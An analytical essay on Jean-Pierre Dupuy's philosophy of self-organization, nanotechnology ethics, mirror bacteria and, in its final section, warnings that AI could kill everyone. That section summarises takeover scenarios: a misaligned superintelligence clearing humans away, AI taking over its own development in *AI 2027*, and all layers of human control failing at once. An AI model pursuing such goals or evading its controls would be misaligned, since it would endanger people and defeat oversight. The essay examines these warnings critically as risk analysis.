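In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living thing as one that continually produces itself. A cell's membrane holds its chemicals together so that they can react, and some of those reactions make the membrane. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but needs people to build and repair it. Maturana and Varela called self-production autopoiesis. Varela later treated it as one case of a more general autonomy, in which a system's processes depend on one another in a closed network.

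The network is closed in its organization, though food and energy still pass through it. The surroundings can trigger a change in the organism, but the organism's own structure determines which change occurs. For example, light prompts lettuce seeds to germinate but tends to keep phacelia seeds from germinating.

### From cells to societies

Dupuy came to these ideas through Illich. In 1976, at Illich's centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico, he met von Foerster, who urged him to contact Atlan and Varela. A French research team then spent two years studying whether the concepts of self-organization could legitimately be transferred between the natural sciences, the social sciences and philosophy. Their work led to a meeting, "Self-organization: from physics to politics", at Cerisy-la-Salle in Normandy from 10 to 17 June 1981. Triclot (2013), in *Les colloques scientifiques à Cerisy*, places it in a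 series of eight scientific meetings there that began with operations research, the mathematics of efficient management, and strongly emphasized transferring formal models between fields.

Dupuy founded CREA the following January with Jean-Marie Domenach and Paul Dumouchel. Until 1986 the "A" in its name stood for autonomy. According to Lavallée, the founders wanted to know whether a society could hold together without a religious foundation. Dupuy thought traditional societies took their unity from a god outside them, which he called an exogenous fixed point. Modern thinkers wanted a society to produce its own unity, but Hobbes's sovereign and Rousseau's general will both come from the people and still end up above them, almost as a god would.

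Dupuy explains this by self-transcendence, the process by which people together produce a force that seems to act on them from outside. His best-known example starts from a puzzle in Freud's account of crowds. Freud thought a crowd holds together because its members love their leader. When the leader disappears, those ties break and panic follows, yet a crowd looks most unified when it panics. Dupuy (2017), in *Social Self–Organization and Self–Deconstruction*, replies that the leader was never an independent cause of the crowd's unity, since each member finds him desirable because the others do. Once he is gone, the members follow the movement of the crowd itself. In both cases, they treat something they are producing as external.

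Market prices have the same form. A fishmonger who finds cod at €12 a kilo has to accept the price, although it comes only from the bids and offers of people like him. Appetite for cod and the size of the catch limit how far its price can move. A speculator, however, buys shares mainly because he expects other people to pay more for them, so the share price may depend on very little except what traders expect one another to pay.

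Girard's theory of imitation gave Dupuy a general account of how people come to depend on one another like this. Girard held that people learn what to want by copying others. Two children may ignore a toy until one of them picks it up, and then both want it. Rivalry also spreads by imitation, until a whole community turns on one victim, and each person believes the victim is guilty because the others believe it. Killing the victim restores peace, and the survivors believe the victim caused both the violence and its end. Girard thought gods began this way. In Dupuy's terms, the group has produced a fixed point and placed it outside itself.

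At another Cerisy meeting in 1983, CREA's researchers examined how scientific this theory was. Anyone can watch children fight over a toy, but Girard had to infer the founding murders from myths and rituals. His theory is therefore much more convincing about fashions and lynch mobs than about the origin of religion.

### Von Foerster's conjecture

During the 1976 seminar, von Foerster is supposed to have told Illich that the more "trivial", or rigid, the relationships between individuals are, the more the whole will appear to them to have a dynamic of its own that escapes their control (reproduced in Chavalarias 2016, *The unlikely encounter between von Foerster and Snowden*). A relationship is trivial if someone who already knows how the others behave learns little by observing one more person. For an outside observer, however, rigid relationships make the whole easier to model.

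Muniesa (2025), in *Estrangement of Meaning in a Wealth of Information*, finds no such conjecture in von Foerster's published work and concludes that the idea is entirely Dupuy's. He illustrates it by comparing a craft workshop with an assembly line. An engineer can easily describe the whole assembly line, but its workers find less meaning in what they do.

Koppel, Atlan and Dupuy (1987), in *Von-Foerster's Conjecture*, turned the idea into a theorem. They represented people as probabilistic automata, machines that move from one state to another with fixed chances, and used information theory to measure how the actions of many connected agents contribute to the behaviour of the whole. A standard inequality shows why some result of this kind should hold. For a committee that votes,

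I(one vote; result | other votes) ≤ H(one vote | other votes)

The left side is how much we learn about the result from one vote when we already know the other votes. The right side is how uncertain we still were about that vote. A vote can't add more information than it contains, so if we could already infer it from the others, we learn nothing new from it.

Suppose three people vote by majority, and each chooses by tossing a coin. Half the time the first two disagree, and the third vote decides the result. Once we know the first two votes, learning the third adds an average of 0.5 bits to what we know about the result. If all three always vote alike, it adds nothing.

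Applying this to a society requires assuming that people follow stable rules and that adding little information is the same as having little power. The second assumption is doubtful. If two committee members always copy the chairwoman, her vote adds no information once we know theirs, even though she decided everything. The mathematics also can't establish that people *feel* powerless, because it applies equally to things without feelings. Shanon and Atlan (1990), in *Von Foerster's theorem on connectedness and organization*, applied the same theorem to poetry, images and music.

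Chavalarias (2015), in *Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden*, the French version of his article, finds support in an experiment that Matthew Salganik and two colleagues published in 2006. More than 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some saw how often others in their group had downloaded each song, and the researchers kept the groups separate to compare them. The more people knew about others' choices, the harder it was to predict which songs would succeed. But a later analysis of the same data found that when social influence was strong, an observer could predict the final outcome from the first downloads.

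This fits the conjecture's claim about outside observers. The evidence for its claim about insiders is weaker, because the experiment measured how predictable success was, not whether listeners felt that events were beyond their control. Quality also had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

### An urn that looks like destiny

Pólya's urn, named after the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya, is a simpler example of an accidental history that can look inevitable. Each ball drawn goes back into the urn with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one black ball and one white ball, the first two draws have four possible outcomes.

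| First two draws | Chance | Black balls added |
|---|---|---|
| Black, black | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 2 |
| Black, white | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1 |
| White, black | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1 |
| White, white | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 0 |

So 0, 1 and 2 added black balls each have a chance of 1/3. The pattern continues. Any particular sequence of n draws with k black balls has the chance k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly k black balls is

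1 / (n + 1)

whatever k is. Every final share of black is therefore equally likely. But in any single run the share settles down. With 10 balls in the urn, one draw can move it by about 8 percentage points, and with 1,000 balls by less than a tenth of a point.

Chavalarias imagines two identical social networks that start with one user each. Every user is equally likely to send the next invitation, and whoever receives it always joins. In his simulation, one network settles at about 80% of the market. An analyst might well mistakenly conclude that it was the better product.

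The resemblance to destiny is exact. Suppose the share of black balls is instead picked at random before the first draw, with every share equally likely, and a huge urn is filled accordingly. People then draw balls and put them back without adding any. A theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that each sequence of colours is as likely as it is in Pólya's urn. Someone who sees only the draws could therefore never tell whether the share was fixed from the start or developed along the way. This supports Dupuy's claim that the accidental course of a technical system looks like fate from inside.

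But the two urns respond very differently to interference. An extra black ball at the start of Pólya's process raises the expected final share of black from 50% to 67%. Added when there are already 1,000 balls, half of them black, it raises that share by only 0.05 percentage points. In the huge urn, an extra ball makes almost no difference at any stage. People who mistake the first kind of history for the second will miss the period when a small effort could have changed the outcome. That is a reason to be wary, at least early on, of Dupuy's advice to treat the future as fixed.

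### Three meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomy" now covers several things, and Dupuy doesn't attribute all of them to machines.

| Meaning | Example | Does Dupuy grant it to machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing oneself | A cell makes its own membrane | No, and perhaps never |
| Escaping one's own members | A panic sweeps along the people who create it | Only by analogy |
| Acting without instruction | A robot finds a route that no programmer specified | Yes |

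In 2004 Dupuy and Grinbaum wrote that the time when people would make machines that replicate like living things had not come "and may never come". (Replication isn't quite the same as self-production, since a mule can't reproduce but still maintains its own body.) They still expected engineers to start processes they couldn't control, which only requires a machine to act in ways nobody specified.

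Such a machine and a panicking crowd both escape the control of the people involved, but for nearly opposite reasons. On von Foerster's conjecture, the members of a crowd lose control of it because they are rigidly connected, which also makes the crowd easy for an outsider to model. Von Neumann's builder is an outsider, but he can't control the machine because it is too complex to model. Making people less rigidly dependent on one another might give them back some control over a crowd, but it wouldn't help an engineer understand his machine.

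### When the same form hides different causes

A formal analogy doesn't show that the same mechanism is at work. A weight on a spring and an electrical circuit can obey the same equation even though they work by different mechanisms. Varela was always reluctant to apply his ideas to society, as Dupuy recalls in his 2017 tribute, but the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann built a theory of society on autopoiesis. Esposito and Hörl (2015), in *Reflexivität und System*, observe that the French and German researchers shared problems, concepts and references, then gradually lost contact.

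Dupuy answers that he used the theory of autonomous systems to bring out ideas already present in older social philosophy, such as Friedrich Hayek's account of markets, rather than to import biology into social theory. This is a fair description of his method, but Hayek is a weak example. As Dupuy himself says, Hayek encountered cybernetics early on, so it's hardly surprising to find cybernetic ideas in his work. And even a very old idea about crowds may be wrong about how they behave.

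Panic is a good test of Dupuy's theory. In December 1979 eleven people died in a crush outside a concert by the Who in Cincinnati, and newspapers reported a stampede. The American sociologist Norris Johnson later studied the statements police had collected, and found little sign of panic and many people trying to help one another. Those at the back kept pressing forward because they couldn't see that anyone was in trouble. The crowd's movement did escape the control of the people in it, as Dupuy's theory describes, but physical pressure seems to have caused it, not contagious fear, so a calming voice would have done little good. The city banned unreserved seating, which removed fans' reason to rush the doors.

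## The nanotechnology programme: engineers who want to be surprised

Dupuy carried his interest in self-organization into the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). In 2002 the US National Science Foundation sponsored a report called *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Its editors, the engineer Mihail Roco and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, wanted to merge nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, a programme they called NBIC convergence.

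The contributors expected direct links between brains and machines and bodies that resist ageing within about twenty years. In *If and Then*, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) quotes their forecast of visual communication "sometimes replacing spoken language when speed is a priority". The editors suggested that the century could end in world peace.

Other people feared what such engineers might build. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the American engineer K. Eric Drexler had imagined assemblers, machines small enough to build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If an assembler takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself and every copy does the same, ten hours allow 36 doublings:

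2^36 ≈ 69 billion assemblers

The calculation assumes that the replicators never run short of material or energy. Drexler warned that runaway replicators might consume the living world, a scenario that became known as grey goo. Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, doubted that assemblers were possible, because atoms would stick to the fingers holding them. In 2004 Drexler wrote that nanoscale factories would not need free-living replicators.

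Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to a wide audience in 2000 with an article in *Wired*. Building a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large factories. Joy thought that using genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might require only knowledge, and that their products might copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up research whose results would be too dangerous.

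Two European reports followed in 2004. Dupuy and Françoise Roure, an economist in the French civil service, wrote one on the ethics and industrial prospects of nanotechnology for the Conseil général des mines, the state's advisory council on mining and industry. Nordmann was rapporteur for the other, written for the European Commission. His group preferred engineering *for* the mind and body to engineering *of* them. Spectacles, for example, help a person with weak eyes, while an implant that added a new sense would be meant to change what a person is.

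### A metaphysics from von Neumann

Dupuy published his main argument that year with Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher. Histories of nanotechnology usually begin with a 1959 talk in which the American physicist Richard Feynman said that nothing in physics forbids arranging things atom by atom. Dupuy and Grinbaum reply that chemists have been rearranging atoms for two centuries, so doing so would not in itself raise a new ethical question. They think a "metaphysical research programme" unites the fields in the NBIC convergence.

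The philosopher Karl Popper used this term for general ideas about the world that guide research although no experiment can test them. Atomism was such an idea for about two thousand years. He thought people could still criticise these ideas rationally once someone had made them explicit.

Dupuy and Grinbaum trace the NBIC programme to von Neumann's 1948 lecture on automata, in which he supposed that builders of sufficiently complex machines would be unable to predict their behaviour. Dupuy and Grinbaum therefore write that, in the future, engineers who want to make something lifelike will "know they are successful when they are surprised by their own creations".

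Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that people will lose control of technology by design, "neither by error nor by terror". They are answering the British astronomer Martin Rees, who warned in 2003 of "terror or error" and, Dupuy reports, put humanity's chance of surviving the century at no better than even. Their nanotechnologist sets off an uncontrollable process on purpose, unlike the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a mistake.

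Dupuy and Grinbaum also argue that the programme first redescribes life as an artefact and then asks whether engineers could make a better one. They cite Damien Broderick, who called early living things "genetic algorithms in planetary numbers" and wondered whether designed nanosystems would "leap straight to design success". But Broderick was an Australian science fiction writer who didn't run a laboratory, and engineers whose designs succeed at once aren't surprised by the result. One contributor to the American report promised that information technologists would monitor and control whatever the others built. Most promoters of NBIC seem to have wanted more control over matter, so Dupuy and Grinbaum attribute to them an aim they would probably have rejected.

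Their laboratory example has the same weakness. In 2003 Israeli scientists used DNA as a scaffold to make transistors out of carbon nanotubes. The DNA assembled itself, but it put the nanotubes where the scientists wanted them, and a nanotube anywhere else would have been a defect. The fatty particles in some Covid vaccines also assemble themselves when the manufacturer mixes the ingredients, and the manufacturer throws away any batch that turns out unexpectedly.

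Directed evolution, for which the American chemist Frances Arnold shared a Nobel prize in 2018, fits the argument somewhat better. A biochemist randomly mutates the gene for an enzyme, tests thousands of variants, keeps the best and repeats the process. She can't predict which mutations will help, but she decides beforehand what the enzyme should do, so she accepts surprises only about the means.

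Some researchers do welcome surprising results. In 2020 an American team made small clumps of frog cells that could move around a dish. A year later they reported that such clumps swept loose cells into piles, which grew into new moving clumps. The team called this "kinematic self-replication", borrowing von Neumann's term for one of his models. The process stops when the loose cells run out, so it is far from grey goo, but it is close to what Dupuy and Grinbaum described.

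### Acting into nature

Dupuy and Grinbaum take their account of the danger from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958), which distinguishes making from acting. A carpenter makes a table according to a plan, and can break it up if he dislikes it. Someone whose speech starts a revolution is acting, since other people carry on what he began and nobody can say where it will end. Arendt thought scientists had begun to act into nature by starting processes that would never have happened without them. A hydrogen bomb, for example, starts a kind of reaction that otherwise takes place in stars. She described the sciences that do this as sciences of "processes of no return".

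People acted into nature long before modern science, though. In 1859 a landowner released about two dozen rabbits in south-eastern Australia, and within seventy years their descendants had overrun most of the continent. Modern science also lets people release things that evolution could not have produced.

Arendt thought people could live with the risks of action because they can forgive what they can't undo and make the future less uncertain through promises. Dupuy and Grinbaum do not discuss these remedies. Forgiving the people who release rabbits doesn't stop the rabbits from spreading, but scientists can promise one another not to start such a process, which is roughly what Joy had in mind.

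### An assessment that never finishes

An ordinary risk study lists possible outcomes, estimates how likely each one is, and recommends a course of action on a particular date. Dupuy and Grinbaum object that society and technology influence each other, so whoever makes the forecast is part of what he is forecasting. They appeal to the physicist Thomas Breuer's theorem that an observer inside a system can never have full information about its state. For example, suppose the observer's memory holds 10 bits and the rest of the system holds 20. The whole has 2^30 possible states, but the memory can hold only 2^10 different records, so many states must share a record.

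Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that society can't make any certain prediction about its own future. The theorem doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because people inside a system may be able to predict some things about it without knowing all its details. A train passenger, for example, may know when the train will arrive without knowing where everyone else is sitting.

Dupuy and Grinbaum propose "ongoing normative assessment", a practice for everyone from individual researchers to the whole public. Through research and public deliberation, people keep revising two images of the future, a hopeful one like the French Plan's and a catastrophic one that includes Dupuy's residual accident. Each image has to be both credible and moving, and Dupuy and Grinbaum admit that these demands conflict. People don't believe an image that is too optimistic, and too much doom paralyses them. Warnings also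 sound far-fetched if they come very early and are useless if they come very late.

The assessment is "normative" because people also revise the standards by which they judge. Many people found test-tube babies repugnant when the first one was born in 1978, and a risk study based on that year's standards would soon have been out of date. But a company could exploit this by building a technology first and waiting for the public to get used to it. Dupuy complains that people get used to catastrophes, yet the method offers no way to tell a better standard from a weaker one.

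To illustrate the method, Dupuy and Grinbaum quote Sir John Stevens, then head of London's police, who said in March 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through, "but my job is to make sure that does not happen". In July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Stevens's remark makes sense in ordinary branching time because, as with a constant yearly risk of nuclear war, an attack is likely sooner or later but each plot is still worth stopping. The useful part of the proposal, repeated assessment while research is under way, doesn't need projected time either. The American scholars David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz had proposed something similar in 2002, called "real-time technology assessment".

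### When an "if" becomes a "then"

Dupuy and Grinbaum concede that most nanotechnology in 2004 consisted of new materials, whose main problem was toxicity. They were more interested in the ideas behind the research, which they thought had ethical effects whether or not anyone built the devices. This is plausible. Assemblers don't exist, but enthusiasm about nanotechnology helped persuade Congress in 2003 to authorise $3.7 billion for research over four years. A doctor who comes to see patients as badly designed machines may also treat them differently, even without nanorobots.

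Nordmann's 2007 essay is the best-known criticism of this kind of discussion. He describes how people can start with a remote possibility and end up treating its consequences as urgent, forgetting the "if". For example, if medicine could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might be like letting people die. From this, some enthusiasts concluded that anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in those deaths.

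He also quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell words through brain signals. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later. The minutes' forecast that "a similar rate of progress" might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 depends entirely on what "similar" means.

| What stays the same each year | Speed in 2020 |
|---|---|
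| Gain in bits per minute | 173 bits a minute |
| Percentage gain | About 1.4 million bits a minute |

Ordinary speech carries around 2,300 bits a minute, so one version falls far short and the other passes it by 2012.

Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource and says people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. He would rather ethicists study deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes already change patients' movements and moods. He exempts global warming from this criticism because people checked that the trend was real before they debated what to do about it.

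Nordmann treats Dupuy as an ally, citing his criticism of the habit of regarding humans as technical systems. He notes that for Dupuy this habit is a catastrophe already in progress, serious even if no future disaster follows. Nordmann's objection doesn't apply to that part of Dupuy's work. But in enlightened doomsaying, Dupuy deliberately drops the "if" by asking people to treat a possible catastrophe as a fixed one. Doing this with grey goo would be exactly the mistake that Nordmann describes.

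One reply to Nordmann is that an unlikely disaster can still deserve attention if it is large enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 1,000 people. The arithmetic is right, but nobody could say whether the chance of grey goo was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, defends speculation about nanotechnology more modestly, as exploratory philosophy that can clarify concepts before anybody has a decision to make. Nordmann largely agrees, since he does not object to thought experiments that nobody mistakes for forecasts.

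Some of the speculation has held up better than Nordmann expected. One of his examples was the worry that machines might read people's minds. In 2023 an implant at Stanford turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, a little under half the speed of conversation. In 2025 researchers there decoded sentences that volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy, and tested a mental password to prevent private thoughts from being decoded. The worry was sound, although engineers did not have to address it for many years.

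### Powders and protests

In the meantime, the practical problems of nanotechnology came mostly from powders and fibres, and toxicologists and regulators dealt with them through ordinary experiments and precaution. In 2008 British researchers injected carbon nanotubes into mice and found that long, straight ones caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. France has required companies to declare the nanomaterials they make or import since 2013. The European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains some nanoparticles, from food in 2022 because its experts could no longer rule out damage to DNA.

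The French government also tried public deliberation, on which ongoing normative assessment depends. The national commission for public debate scheduled 17 meetings on nanotechnology between October 2009 and February 2010. Protesters shouted down speakers at several of them, and the organisers had to abandon the one in Grenoble. A Grenoble group called Pièces et main d'œuvre argued that taking part meant accepting. The protesters silenced people who wanted to discuss the subject, but they had a point about the timing. The state had opened a large nanotechnology centre in Grenoble in 2006 and had announced another €70 million for research five months before the debate began, so people had little reason to think they could still say no.

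### A cell with unknown parts

Biologists came closer than nanotechnologists to redesigning life. In 2010 Craig Venter's institute put a chemically synthesised genome into a bacterium, and Venter described the result as a species whose parent was a computer. Dupuy and Grinbaum had predicted that life would be redescribed in this way. By 2016 the team had reduced the genome to 473 genes, but they didn't know what 149 of them did. Their first attempts to design a minimal genome from existing knowledge had failed, so they had to find out which genes the cell needed by trial and error. They wanted a cell they could understand completely, so they took each surprise as a sign of how much they still had to learn.

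In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had assembled a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living components. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the cell could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, though it wasn't alive in the usual sense.

### The organism that biologists decided not to build

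Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Living things use almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because too many molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

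In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to one. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might be unable to attack it, and most antibiotics wouldn't work. It might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water. Biologists have a fairly good idea how to make this replicator, unlike Drexler's assemblers. In an article for Think Global Health, two of the 38 say that such bacteria could be feasible in 10 to 30 years and that some of their co-authors had spent years working towards them.

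The danger is still only inferred. The American National Academies note that important evidence for assessing it is missing, and British government advisers have pointed out that the reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect normal cells. The only way to find out for certain would be to build the bacterium, and that experiment might be impossible to undo.

Governments and international bodies have responded fairly quickly. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks extraordinarily high, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a precautionary global moratorium. In July the United States prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists and officials met again in Singapore in late September. But *The Straits Times* points out that there is no binding global ban and that many restrictions don't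 cover privately funded work.

The 38 scientists have given up on building mirror bacteria, but they still value surprise in research. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of them say that many breakthroughs in synthetic biology were unforeseen and depended on the freedom to do research. Surprise was not the attraction of mirror bacteria, however. The laws of chemistry are almost exactly the same for left and right, so a mirror copy of a familiar bacterium, living on mirror-image food, should behave just as the original does, and its builders would count that as success. The scientists fear that it might escape by accident or that somebody might release it deliberately, whereas Dupuy and Grinbaum had in mind a loss of control by design.

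The case also bears on Nordmann's criticism, because biologists have devoted a great deal of ethical concern to something that may be decades away. But it passes his own test. He accepts a scenario as a reasonable subject if it supports research that somebody is already paying for, and Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* mentions two American grants linked to mirror life in 2019. The warning described only what might happen if someone built the organism, yet this was enough to make some of the biologists who wrote it abandon a long-standing goal. Dupuy's claim that a merely possible catastrophe leaves people unmoved doesn't hold for them.

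Their choice was unusually easy, though. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Some people have hoped to use mirror bacteria to make long-lasting drugs, but WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says chemists may be able to make enough of the useful molecules without them.

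Deciding what to do about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, will be harder. It could help researchers produce mirror-image drugs, which resist breakdown in the body, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. Some scientists want to stop there, but they have not reached agreement. Stopping would mean giving up discoveries they want and can't yet foresee, which is a much greater sacrifice than giving up a bacterium hardly anyone needs.

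## Warnings about artificial intelligence

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) say that it could kill everyone, but most of them have kept building it, unlike the biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria. Dupuy has studied both warnings and the early history of AI, and his Stanford profile presents *The Mechanization of the Mind* as a history of the foundations of both AI and cognitive science. Yet he has written little about the dangers of AI itself, and his most relevant work is still the 2004 paper with Grinbaum on losing control by design. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* had already led many people to compare AI researchers with the makers of the atomic bomb when Dupuy published an essay on the film in early 2024, but the essay, *L'énigme Oppenheimer*, discusses only the bomb.

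Grinbaum, who chairs the digital ethics committee of the French atomic energy commission, has written much more about AI, including the books *Les robots et le mal* (2019) and *Parole de machines* (2023). He proposes that machines in moral dilemmas, such as a driverless car that can't avoid hitting somebody, choose at random, so that no machine judges who should die. But an engineer would still have to decide which situations call for a random choice.

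In 2022 Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis argued that language models should mark the text they produce, because people readily attribute thoughts and feelings to a fluent machine. They suggested hiding a code in letters at equal intervals, such as every fiftieth letter, but rewriting a few sentences can break it. They later proposed that laboratories screen research on language models the way biologists screen experiments that could help someone make a weapon. None of these ordinary precautions requires people to treat a disaster as fixed.

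Neither man seems to have applied enlightened doomsaying to AI, and no other well-known author seems to have done so in detail. Any match between Dupuy's theory of time and the warnings about AI is therefore an inference rather than a claim he made.

### A condition, a date and a percentage

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human, would kill everyone. Blanc (2026) summarises their argument in *L'IA va-t-elle tous nous tuer?* with an analogy. If the AI's goals differed even slightly from ours, it would clear us away without hatred, much as builders clear an anthill from a building site.

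The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional warning, like those of the French traffic service, and it fits ordinary branching time. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, says that Yudkowsky and Soares claim superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But they give no date, and they wrote the book to persuade governments to ban the technology. El Louadi examines three links in the argument: an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment. Only the third bears directly on the title, because a proof that nobody can build a superintelligence would make the warning unnecessary, but not false.

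Blanc lists four uncertain assumptions behind the argument: an AI that is autonomous and general, goals that stay coherent over time, the ability to act on a large scale in the physical world, and the failure of every layer of human control at once. She concludes that the risk is real but not a fate. If each assumption had an independent 50% chance of being true, the risk would be

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

But the book is about what would happen if the first assumption were true. That leaves three, and the risk rises to 12.5% if each has a 50% chance of being true, or 73% if each has a 90% chance. The assumptions probably aren't independent, because an AI with coherent goals and a long reach would be harder to control. People who agree on the structure of the argument can therefore disagree widely about its conclusion.

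If governments heeded Yudkowsky and Soares and enforced a perfect ban, the absence of a catastrophe would not show whether the warning had been right, as with other heeded warnings. The ban would become hard to defend politically, because people would forgo possible medicines and profits every year without any sign that they had been in danger.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI might take over its own development. Its dates make it easier to check than a warning without them. In one of its two endings, the companies race ahead and AI exterminates humanity. In the other, they slow down and people survive. The two endings make this scenario another branching tree, although its title sounds like a prophecy.

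In early 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that pace, an event they had placed 30 months after publication would take

30 / 0.65 ≈ 46 months

which moves it from October 2027 to February 2029. This is only a rough adjustment, since the scenario expects progress to speed up. Grading gives the public a way to test a dated warning before the disaster is due, which the collapsologist Yves Cochet never offered. But it tests only the early steps, and an accurate forecast of AI's abilities doesn't show that AI would kill anyone. If companies slowed down because of the scenario, its dates would also pass quietly, and people who remembered only the title would probably call it a failure.

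Other warnings give a probability. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest. Durano (2026) reports in *IApocalypse* that Coxon put the risk of human extinction by the end of the decade at 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported the figure on the BBC the next day. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and her colleagues published in 2024, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was about 5%. Blanc remarks that no engineer would agree to build a bridge with a one in twenty chance of collapsing. The 10% and 5% figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers were estimating AI's long-run effects and Coxon was talking about a few years.

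Activists often collect such figures under the name "p(doom)", as in Pause IA's French list, *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*. The American researcher Paul Christiano, who appears on the list, showed in 2023 how much such an estimate depends on the question asked.

| What might happen | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of someone building powerful AI | 20% |
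| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period | 46% |

It also matters whether a forecaster has allowed for people's reactions. Someone who says 10% while expecting a worldwide ban must think the technology far more dangerous than someone who says 10% while expecting no response.

A warning of this kind is almost impossible to discredit. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that the risk by 2030 is 10% or zero. If nothing happens by then, belief in the 10% should fall only to

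(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence of whether Coxon was right, even if nobody had listened to him. Since a careless forecaster would be as hard to refute as an honest one, it's reasonable to ask where the number comes from. It can't be calculated from past cases, because there is no record of earlier superintelligences. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replies that people should take even a small probability of catastrophe seriously. That seems right for any figure near 5%, but a probability of one in a billion wouldn't justify the same sacrifices.

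On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took another approach in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. According to the news agency ANI, he committed Anthropic to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Such an appeal can succeed without anyone deciding whether a disaster would otherwise have come, because people can check whether the evaluators have arrived and what they have found.

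The appeal to slow down AI development comes close to Dupuy's idea of postponing a catastrophe, although he hasn't made the connection. Its weakness is that companies must agree before any of them acts. A company can admit evaluators by itself without falling far behind, but it loses ground if it alone slows down, so slowing down is much harder than admitting evaluators. The appeal is also less believable when the person making it continues to release more powerful systems.

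### Warnings that start races

A warning can also make a dangerous technology look attractive, since anything powerful enough to destroy the world might make its owner very rich. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of AI as capable as a human. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the goal, helped the laboratory DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, so his ranking isn't reliable. But OpenAI's founders did worry about what Google might do with the technology, and in 2021 several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic to develop AI more safely.

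Each founder could sincerely believe that one more careful company would reduce the danger. Suppose that a careless company working alone has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A careful rival, whose system would carry a 5% risk, joins in and has an even chance of finishing first. The risk falls to

(10% + 5%) / 2 = 7.5%

But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds four percentage points to each figure, the risk becomes

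(14% + 9%) / 2 = 11.5%

The careful company has then made matters worse. In this example, its entry does harm if hurrying adds more than 2.5 points. These numbers are invented, but anyone who says "better us than them" needs to estimate how much their own entry speeds up the race.

Dupuy's essay on Oppenheimer describes the classic case. The Americans justified their atomic bomb by the danger that Hitler would get one first. Dupuy says that a German bomb was no longer in prospect by the end of 1942, and that the Americans had reason to suspect this from their spies and later from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who escaped to the Allies in 1943. He asks why a man with Oppenheimer's famous scruples carried on. Dupuy is a little hard on him, since Allied investigators didn't find firm proof that Germany had no bomb until November 1944. But after that, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is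 known to have left the project on moral grounds.

The case also counts against Dupuy's claim that only what belongs to the future can influence the present. Fear of a German bomb that never existed helped persuade the American government to spend about two billion dollars building its own.

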